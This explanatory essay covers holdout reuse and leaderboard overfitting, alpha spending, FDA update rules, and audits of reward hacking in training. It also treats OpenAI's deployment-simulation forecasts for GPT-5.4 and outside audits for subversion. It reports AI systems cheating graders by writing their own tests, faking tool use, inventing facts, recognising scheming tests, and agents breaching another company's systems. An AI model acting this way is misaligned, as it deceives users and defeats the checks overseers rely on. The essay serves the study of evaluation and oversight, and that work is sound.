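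The developer can remove the false gain by scoring the winner once on new items, but the problem returns if the developer also makes changes in response to that score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a limit on this effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything the developer has learned from the held-out set can be written in *k* bits, where a pass-or-fail verdict is one bit, the next result is at most 2^*k* times as likely to mislead as it would be on fresh data.

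On 500 items, a score near 50% has a 2.5% chance of being off by more than 5 points. Five pass/fail verdicts can come out 32 ways, so after five the chance of an error that large is at most 32 × 2.5% = 80%. After six, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. With 10,000 items, an error that large is so unlikely that the limit is still useful after about seventy verdicts. These limits assume that developers use the verdicts in the most damaging way possible, which few would do.

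### A leaderboard score without any skill

Blum and Hardt (2015) discuss machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder*. The organiser typically publishes a set of test questions and keeps the answers secret. Participants submit lists of answers, and a public leaderboard shows how many were right.

Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A participant who hasn't read any of them submits 400 random lists. Each list scores about 50%, with a standard error of half a point, and the best of the 400 will score about 51.5%. But the participant can do better by combining them. Reversing every answer in the lists that scored below 50% brings the average of all 400 to 50.4%. The participant then takes a majority vote on each question. On average 201.6 of the 400 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right on about 56% of the questions. (Blum and Hardt's own version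 discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which gives about 54.5%.)

The combined list would score 50% on new questions, but its 56% would be more than 12 standard errors above chance if it were the participant's only submission. The false gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions, so a list combined from 1,600 random ones would score about 62%.

### A budget for interim looks

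Trial statisticians face a simpler version of this problem when they analyse results before a trial ends. If the lung-drug company tests its results at the 5% level after each fifth of the data arrives, and stops at the first significant result, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of passing. That is less than the 23% for five independent endpoints, because each look includes all the earlier data. With ten looks, the chance is about 19%.

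The usual remedy is alpha spending, named after the symbol for the tolerated rate of false positives. The company decides in advance how much of its 5% it may use by the time a given share of the data is in. Under the simplest schedule, that amount is proportional to the share of data collected. If the monitoring committee first looks after a fifth of the data, it can use 1%, so it needs a p-value below 0.01 to stop. If it next looks at the halfway point, it can use another 1.5%. The committee can add or drop looks without exceeding the total, provided it doesn't time them according to the results.

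Many trials reserve most of their allowed false-positive rate for the final analysis. One common schedule for five looks at the data requires a p-value below about 0.00001 at the first look and about 0.04 at the last, so the final test is only slightly stricter than it would be without the earlier looks.

A model developer could use alpha spending for a rule that stops a run when the gold score falls. But alpha spending assumes that a drug company keeps asking the same question about the same drug. Model developers often ask a new question each time, about a model they built in response to earlier answers.

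### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for that situation. It needs a practice set that the developer can study freely, and a held-out set of similar items that only the algorithm can read. It works as follows:

1. Whoever runs the check sets a threshold, say 3 points, and a budget, say 10.
2. The developer submits a model, and the algorithm scores it on both sets.
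3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, give or take some random noise, the algorithm returns the practice score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and takes one off the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If a model scores 62% on the practice set and 61% on the held-out set, the developer sees 62% and learns only that the scores are close. If the next model scores 70% and 62%, the developer might see 62.4%, and the budget falls to 9. Developers therefore use up the budget mainly by submitting models that score much higher on the practice items than they would on new ones.

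With high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the truth until the developer has used up the budget for such models. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set. The proof assumes that the held-out items are independent random draws from the population of interest, that each score is an average over items, and that the developer has no other access to the held-out set.

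However, for 100 questions, a margin of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the theorem requires about 55 million held-out items. If the developer had fixed all 100 questions in advance, a standard bound would require about 1,700. Even using a new set of 1,700 items for every question would take only 170,000 in total. Thresholdout may well work with far fewer items than 55 million, but nobody has proved that its answers are accurate in that case.

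Blum and Hardt's Ladder method is for leaderboards, where only each participant's best score matters. When a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one. This would severely weaken the random-list attack. Even without a margin, only six or seven of the 400 random lists would set a new record on average, so the participant would learn almost nothing about the rest.

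Under the Ladder, the worst possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than the square root, but the proven bound is loose. For 400 submissions and 10,000 questions, the bound is about 16 points, far more than the attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. In Blum and Hardt's experiment with 4,000 questions, the Ladder's error was much smaller than that, and no larger than luck would produce among as many random lists as there were submissions.

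The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This is a weakness on any site where a company can enter dozens of variants.

Both methods protect only against learning the particular items in the held-out set, not against tricks such as padding, which also inflate scores on new items.

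### Milder damage in practice

Blum and Hardt also looked for overfitting in a real competition, in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photos. The organiser, Kaggle, scored 1,785 submissions on 12,000 test photos, using 3,600 for the public leaderboard and the other 8,400 for the final ranking. Overfitting to the public photos would have made the teams' public scores better than their final ones. Among the 50 best submissions, the public scores were slightly worse, and the difference was no larger than random splits of the photos would produce.

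One explanation is that participants who only check whether their latest submission clearly beats their previous best are using an ordinary leaderboard much like the Ladder. The top submissions also tended to fail on the same photos, which limits how much their scores can differ by chance, as with checkpoints from a single run. The teams also knew that the hidden photos would decide the final ranking, so they had little reason to tune their submissions to the public score.

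This is one competition, and Kaggle's forums contain many complaints about inflated public scores. The reassuring result probably also depends on people making the submissions, because a program that tries hundreds of changes overnight and keeps whichever ones raise the score is closer to the random-list attack than to a team that submits a few times a week.

### Updates to medical AI

Medical AI needs both kinds of protection, because regulators must approve software that its makers want to keep improving. In the past, the FDA approved only locked algorithms, and each update needed its own review. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can include in its original application a plan that describes future updates, how it will develop, test and release them, and what effects it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan,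 the company doesn't need a new application for each update. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the company must carry out the updates exactly as planned.

A product can get worse even when every update follows the plan. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied this with simulations, after the FDA had proposed such plans but before it had said how they should test updates. Suppose an update is acceptable if it improves sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software catches) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and lowers neither by more than 5 points. In one simulation, each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the next update does the reverse, so both measures fall by 1.25 points every two updates.

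Every update is acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowers both sensitivity and specificity by 1.25 percentage points. Software that started at 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity would have 74.5% and 76.5% after twenty updates. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials for a series of drugs that are each "not much worse" than the last.

Comparing every update with the first version would prevent a long slide below the starting point, but the company could still lose all the improvements made since. This rule performed worst in another simulation, where the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between better and worse stretches. Comparing each update with the latest version, which had caused the slide in the first simulation, gave the best average performance in the second.

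Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and rejecting it at the first failed test. Much as in alpha spending, each round of tests uses up part of an allowance for bad approvals, but the company gets that part back after a fixed period. Otherwise, a product updated for years would use up its allowance, and no further updates could be approved. In simulations, the method controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

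It also avoids reusing test data, because it tests every update on patients whose data arrived after the company proposed that update. A company that validated each update on the same 1,000 scans would repeat the mistake of the developer with 20 checkpoints. Old data may not be usable anyway, since an update may need a measurement that nobody took at the time.

Even with new data, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out, the guarantee holds only if the data keep the same distribution over time, which is doubtful when hospitals and patients change. The true answer can also arrive late. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer that its developer checks against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. By then the test result may have influenced which patients the doctors examined.

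Language-model developers who call each model "safer than its predecessor" should worry about the same gradual decline, particularly if they accept a small drop on one safety test in exchange for a gain on another.

### Reporting a gold score or choosing by it

A gold-standard check stays reliable longest if the developer uses it only to report how good a finished model is. For that purpose, a random sample of human checks can correct a cheaper grader's score. Suppose an AI judge passes 800 of an agent's 1,000 attempts at a task, and people check 100 attempts chosen at random. They find 15 that the judge wrongly passed and 3 that it wrongly failed, so the judge's pass rate is about 12 percentage points too high. The corrected pass rate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

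*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a general version, in which people can check suspicious attempts more often if each correction gets proportionally less weight. The estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, as long as the evaluator sets the probability of each check beforehand and samples at random.

Choosing between models is harder. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses a similar correction to find the best of several configurations with few human checks. Because the developer decides along the way what to check next and when to stop, ordinary confidence intervals are not valid, for the same reason that five interim looks inflate the error rate. The method instead uses wider intervals that remain valid whenever the developer stops.

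MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that using a check to choose a model is still much safer than training on the check. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas would produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, of which 90 pass, and 900 are misaligned, of which 90 also pass. If the developer tests each model only after training it and keeps the first that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Finding it takes between five and six training runs on average.

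If the developer adds the test to the training reward instead, MacDermott expects the chance to be about 10%. The estimate assumes that a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass, so training would make misaligned models pass without changing their goals. MacDermott concedes that this half of the argument isn't a proof, since nobody can be sure what path training would take.

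The 50% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which a commenter on the essay doubts. Alignment may be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the results cancel out and the chance returns to 10%. A developer who kept trying until a model passed would get an aligned one 10% of the time, no better than MacDermott's estimate for training on the test.

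*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that training on a test can also change how many models are aligned. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times likelier an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. If training on the test early, before a model can fake its answers, made 60% of models aligned instead of 50%, the developer would be better off even if the test could no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. This is possible in principle, but the developer would have no working test left to confirm it.

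MacDermott's distinction seems right for a handful of separate runs. But developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, as MacDermott acknowledges, and the more runs they try this way, the closer choosing among runs comes to training on the check.

### Spending strong audits during training

Some researchers put the strong check into the training reward on purpose, because a weak grader alone can train a model to give wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tested this with a small language model that had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, while the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers in full and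 used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, asked which answers a developer should check when it can't check them all. In their main task, a 4-billion-parameter model solves programming problems but can cheat by writing its own test function, which the weak grader runs. They started from a checkpoint that cheated successfully in about a quarter of its answers and trained it for another 40 steps. They ran the strong check, a full set of tests, on about a third of the answers that passed the weak grader.

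As in the experiments with rubrics and leaky tests, training compares each answer with the others to the same problem, here 16 in all. A cheating answer therefore gains most when few others pass. If it is the only one to pass, training pushes the model towards it about 15 times as hard as it would if 15 of the 16 passed. So Li and colleagues first audited the groups of answers with the fewest passes.

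| Passing answers audited | Successful cheating in the last ten steps | Audits used |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% | 0 |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

The size of the penalty mattered too. A pass earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a caught cheat also got 0.5, a group in which every pass was a caught cheat would have identical scores, and the model would learn nothing from it. Li and colleagues gave caught cheats −2.5, which is as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it, so training discouraged a caught cheat as strongly as it would have rewarded an uncaught one. However, checking only 10% of the passing answers was too little and left cheating at 40 to 45%.

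Removing the cheating did not measurably improve the model's accuracy on new programming problems. In a single comparison on arithmetic puzzles, accuracy was 5.3 points higher than with random groups.

The weighting that makes random audits accurate for reporting worked less well here. In the puzzle task, it counted each caught cheat for others that nobody had checked, so the caught cheat's score was about −5.9 instead of −0.8. This also suppressed cheating, but the resulting models' solve rate on new puzzles was 6 to 12 points lower than that of models trained with the fewest-passes rule, apparently because the large corrections made training erratic. An adapted version of the correction from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* failed in the same task, with cheating rising to 65%, though Li and colleagues ran it only once.

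Once the strong check is part of the reward, it is no longer held out. Li and colleagues also used it to count the cheating, so they could have missed any trick that fooled it. They treat the check as reliable and warn that training would push a model towards the check's blind spots. The programming task provides some separate evidence, because one can see without running the strong check whether an answer defines its own test function. By the end of training, fewer than 0.5% of answers defined one under the fewest-passes rule, compared with more than 80% under random groups. But these were short runs on small models, and a developer who trained this way for longer would need another check, kept out of training, to judge the result.

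The team also registered predictions in a dated log. Before 16 of the runs, they calculated from the starting checkpoint whether the audits would, on balance, push the model towards or away from cheating. From this they predicted whether cheating would end below 2% or stay at 10% or more. Thirteen predictions held. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%, each closer to the predicted threshold. When the team continued the 7.9% run, they predicted that cheating would stay below 10%, but it rose to 40.5%.

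Li and colleagues also designed a more flexible rule for choosing audits, which did better than the fewest-passes rule by their own calculation. They registered a test of this prediction, and it failed. In actual training, the flexible rule left cheating at 48%, compared with 31% for the simpler rule. The calculated push against cheating was stronger under the flexible rule throughout the run, so this calculated measure had become a proxy that improved while the result got worse.

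## Registering the predictions and pass marks of a safety evaluation

Li and colleagues risked being wrong in public when they registered their prediction about the flexible audit rule, and the prediction did turn out to be wrong. A developer can take the same risk with a whole model by recording how often it expects the model to misbehave after release, then publishing what happened. A team at OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and described the results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

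### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, starts from real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, after software has removed identifying details. Suppose a user asked for a cake recipe, scaled it up for thirty guests and then asked how much flour to buy. The software keeps the conversation through that last question and replaces GPT-5.2's answer with a new one from GPT-5.4. Another OpenAI model, the grader, labels the new answer. If the grader labels 25 in 100,000 such answers hateful, the team forecasts the same rate for answers to the public. After release, the same grader labels a sample of real answers.

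Using one grader throughout makes the comparison fair, but any deception that it misses before release it will also miss afterwards.

The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content OpenAI doesn't want its models to produce, such as hate, extremist propaganda and replies that feed a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The oddest is "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model does a calculation in its web-browsing tool but acts as if it had searched for something.

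### What the team registered

The team registered three hypotheses on OSF:

1. The simulation's forecasts are more accurate than assuming that every rate stays where it was under GPT-5.2. This was the main hypothesis.
2. They are more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real prompts that OpenAI already used to test its models. This covers only nine categories.
3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour appears in more than about 3 in 100,000 answers.

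It also fixed the categories, a two-week measurement window, the scoring rule and the statistical tests.

Williams and colleagues say they registered on 6 March, before the release, but the release appears to have been on 5 March. The window was due to open seven days after release and opened on 12 March, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is also dated 5 March. A time-zone difference might explain the discrepancy. Either way, they registered before the window opened, so nobody could have seen its results by then.

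On 20 April the team amended the registration to update its forecasts, which had changed because the team made the simulation more realistic. It left the rest of the registration unchanged. The public had been using GPT-5.4 for more than six weeks by then, so the data already existed inside OpenAI. The team says that none of its members looked at the outcomes until 21 April. Blinded amendments are acceptable in drug trials, where separate staff often hold the treatment codes, but here outsiders have to rely on the team's statement. The statement seems credible, if only because the main hypothesis failed anyway.

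The third hypothesis held, though the test was weak. The team's automated audit found nothing new. A behaviour at the threshold rate would turn up about 20 times in the sample of 700,000, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is 0.5%. But this calculation assumes that the audit catches everything that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for that is one retrospective success, in which an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 answers would have found calculator hacking before release.

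### Scoring one category by hand

The scoring rule measures how surprising the real data are if the forecast is right. With a forecast share *p* and an observed share *θ*, the loss per answer is

−[*θ* ln *p* + (1 − *θ*) ln(1 − *p*)]

and lower is better. For hate, the simulation forecast 25.1 cases per 100,000 answers, GPT-5.2's rate had been 17.9, and GPT-5.4's turned out to be 39.0. Over 100,000 answers the losses are:

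- Simulation: 39.0 × 8.290 + 25.1 = 348.4
- GPT-5.2's rate: 39.0 × 8.628 + 17.9 = 354.4

The 8.290 is −ln 0.000251, and the second term in each line very nearly equals the forecast. The simulation scores 6.0 points better in this category.

This rule gives far more weight to common misbehaviour than to rare misbehaviour. The simulation forecast 1.3 cases of extremism per 100,000 and the real figure was 4.6, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5. It loses about 2.5 points relative to a perfect forecast. For invented facts, the simulation forecast 127 and the real figure was 322. That miss is proportionally smaller but loses about 105 points. Most developers would presumably rather be surprised by invented facts than by extremist propaganda. Williams and colleagues say that they too care more about ratios, but chose this rule because ratios don't suit statistical testing. Their registered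 measure was therefore not an especially close proxy for what they cared about.

To get a p-value, the team averaged the differences in loss across the nine categories. If neither set of forecasts were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either set. The team therefore recalculated the average for all 512 possible combinations of signs and counted how often it favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did.

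### Three sets of results

| Version | Main hypothesis: beats GPT-5.2's rates | Second hypothesis: beats Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Amended on 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

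The results never supported the main hypothesis. Its brief improvement in April came from a typing error. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the old rates seem to predict GPT-5.4's very badly. Correcting the number in the formula moves the average by about 11 points per category, which accounts for the whole difference between the last two rows.

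The second hypothesis is harder to judge. The team made its forecast blind, but after seeing the outcomes it found a mistake in its estimates from Challenging Prompts. Fixing the mistake made that rival stronger and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues write that the final result shouldn't count as confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05. The rival was also fairly weak, because the team turned its scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through just three earlier models.

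Both corrections hurt the team's own method, which is a good reason to trust the account.

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall when the rate actually tripled. Underestimating such a behaviour is more dangerous than overestimating it when deciding whether to release a model.

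To find the cause of its forecast errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own public conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the largest errors remained. This suggests that the errors came more from differences between the replay software and the real product than from changes in what users asked. The team estimates that its largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a faithful replay. It says it has since fixed the main suspected fault. The team proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so the explanation still needs to be tested with a new registered forecast for a later model.

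### Where the 92% comes from

Few people will have heard about the main hypothesis. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the simulation had predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), described the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered but left out the failure of the main test.

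The 92% is 12 correct directions out of 13. It counts how often the simulation correctly said whether a category would become more or less common, in cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5:

| Release | Timing of the forecasts | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Retrospective | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Retrospective | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Before seeing outcomes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
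| All | | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Only four of the thirteen cases belong to the blinded forecast, and none of this was the registered test. The filter also can't be applied on release day, because nobody knows then which categories will change by half or more. Across all 27 cases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Three of the Challenging Prompts misses were ties in the extremism category, where it found no failures in any model and so gave no direction.

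The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Because the categories range from about 1 to more than 300 cases per 100,000, almost any sensible forecast would correlate well. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is just under 0.9 for both the simulation and a forecast that simply copies GPT-5.2's rates.

The forecasts that OpenAI published in March did worse than the April ones. The system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, gave figures for the eleven kinds of unwanted content. It had eight of them falling from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and three rising. In the later measurements, eight rose and three fell, and the card had the direction right for four of the eleven. For the nine categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, the improved simulation got seven directions right, against four for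 the card. (The card's baseline figures for GPT-5.2 differ somewhat from the paper's.)

The simulation may still be useful. It beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot, and those are the changes a developer most wants to be warned about. But this advantage is a hypothesis to test on the next model. Without the registration, it could easily have been presented as the main result, and outsiders could not have learned that the planned comparison found neither method better.

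### A registered trial with 153 novices

A forecast of misbehaviour doesn't cover harm that people do with a model's help. People have long feared that chatbots could teach amateurs to make dangerous viruses. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025. It was unclear whether this ability would help a beginner much in a laboratory.

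Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial run by the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and leading AI models with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each person worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

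The team registered the trial before it began and the analysis plan before unblinding. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the staff who judged their samples didn't. The primary endpoint was finishing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%, p = 0.759).

Other results looked better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. Using a statistical model devised afterwards to pool all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

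A writer could have led with the 21 steps or the p-value of 0.025 to raise the alarm, or with the 5.2% to calm people down. Registration settled which result came first. Hong and colleagues also declared their amendments. One, made after the study had ended but before unblinding, lowered the amount of virus that counted as success.

But the null result is weak evidence of safety. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the primary endpoint, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

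Drug trials test whether a treatment works, so a small, noisy trial usually hurts the company that ran it. Safety tests create the opposite incentive, because a developer that wants to find "no significant difference" can get that result by testing too few people. The pass mark should therefore be an upper limit on the size of the effect. For example, a developer could register that its model passes only if the data rule out a doubling of the success rate, a standard this trial would have failed.

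Choosing the limit requires a judgement about real-world risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so neither the result nor the interval should reassure anyone about current models.

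### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, a language model can often detect that it is being tested. To measure how noticeable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave finished transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They also had a monitor check the model's written reasoning for thoughts about graders or oversight.

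| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0.8–29% |

Most of the clues that a task was a test were in its format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. It hardly matters if a model recognises a mathematics exam, since it has little reason to do anything but answer. Recognition is more worrying in tests for scheming. In 27% of those runs, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. One large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the share was 44%, raised that average considerably, and in eight of the fifteen scheming tests the model never wrote this.

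Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Some models respected warnings less often in tests than in real use, and OpenAI thinks this may be partly because of what the models guessed the tests were for. A developer therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that it overstates how well the model behaves in real use.

Simulated deployment avoids most of this because the conversations are real, but it can't replace artificial tests. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophic failure might be much rarer. To see how a model acts in a rare and dangerous situation, a developer has to construct one, which leaves signs that the situation is artificial.

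Agents are also difficult to evaluate, because a coding agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites, and it is risky to let an untested model take them for real. The team had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, the old code and similar resources, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the runs apart. However, the team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, strengthening the judge along the way, so a different judge might still spot the difference.

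Outsiders can't easily repeat the main study because the conversations are private. The team tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check, but not for holding a company to a precise pass mark.

### Who can hold a developer to its plan

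In the system card, OpenAI wrote that "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories would have led it to investigate further, but it gave no number. The rate for extremism later rose about fivefold, the rate for hate roughly doubled, and replies that encourage emotional dependence rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. These rates are for the model alone, before OpenAI's other safeguards, and most are still very low. Without a pass mark, nobody can say whether GPT-5.4 passed with these results.

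OpenAI also changed some measures after it had the results. One part of the card covers monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell from a model's written reasoning what the model is doing. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had improved substantially on the agentic misalignment tests and slipped on tests with impossible tasks. On 24 April, it published a revised analysis of the same model, using a new method to filter out noise. The revised results showed a substantial decline on agentic misalignment and an improvement on impossible tasks.

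OpenAI then announced that it would drop two tests, both of which had shown declines, from future cards until it had repaired them. Its staff had read individual cases and concluded that much of the apparent decline came from a mismatch between the monitor and the grader. They may well be right, and the company declared the change with a date and reasons, which most of the trial investigators in the earlier audits did not do. But if a company looks for faults mainly in the tests its model does badly on, the remaining tests will make the model look better than it is, even if every repair is justified.

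Companies also write the policies that should supply firm pass marks. These frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, describe how a company will keep the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve of them, notes that companies may update their policies as they learn more about the risks and refine their tests. Anthropic's policy was then at version 2.2.

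There are good reasons to let a company revise its thresholds. A threshold written before anyone had seen a capable model may measure the wrong thing, and a company stuck with it might hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one that passed. But a company learns most about its thresholds when a model is about to cross one, which is also when it has most to gain from moving them. A drug company faces the same temptation, but it has to persuade a regulator that it changed the plan before seeing the results, whereas a company that writes its own policy can approve its own changes. It could at least date each version and finish evaluating the current model under the old thresholds.

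Outside evaluators could partly take the place of the regulator. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, argued in September 2026 that testing only the finished model isn't enough. It cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo believed that the problem arose much earlier in development, when only evaluators working inside OpenAI could have caught it. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November.

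Apollo's part resembles a registered study. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the means of controlling them. The team will judge four claims, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

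- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Because the claims were public before the work was due to start, Apollo can't quietly replace one that turns out badly for OpenAI with an easier one. But the claims lack a pass mark. One attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, while it isn't clear how many missed cases would refute the fourth.

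The publication terms are unusual, and in some ways better than a company policy. Apollo will publish two reports that list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say if OpenAI declines. OpenAI can therefore keep evidence out of the reports, but it can't easily hide that it has done so.

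These terms don't protect the scope of the work, which OpenAI must agree to. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, evaluators can speak only to certain staff, and none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat.

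In early December, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disputed the scope of the assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented what was only the initial access. Chen said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more.

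Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell who is right. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. One part of one training run might be enough to test the first claim for that run, but it would show very little about the third, which concerns what models have done inside OpenAI since.
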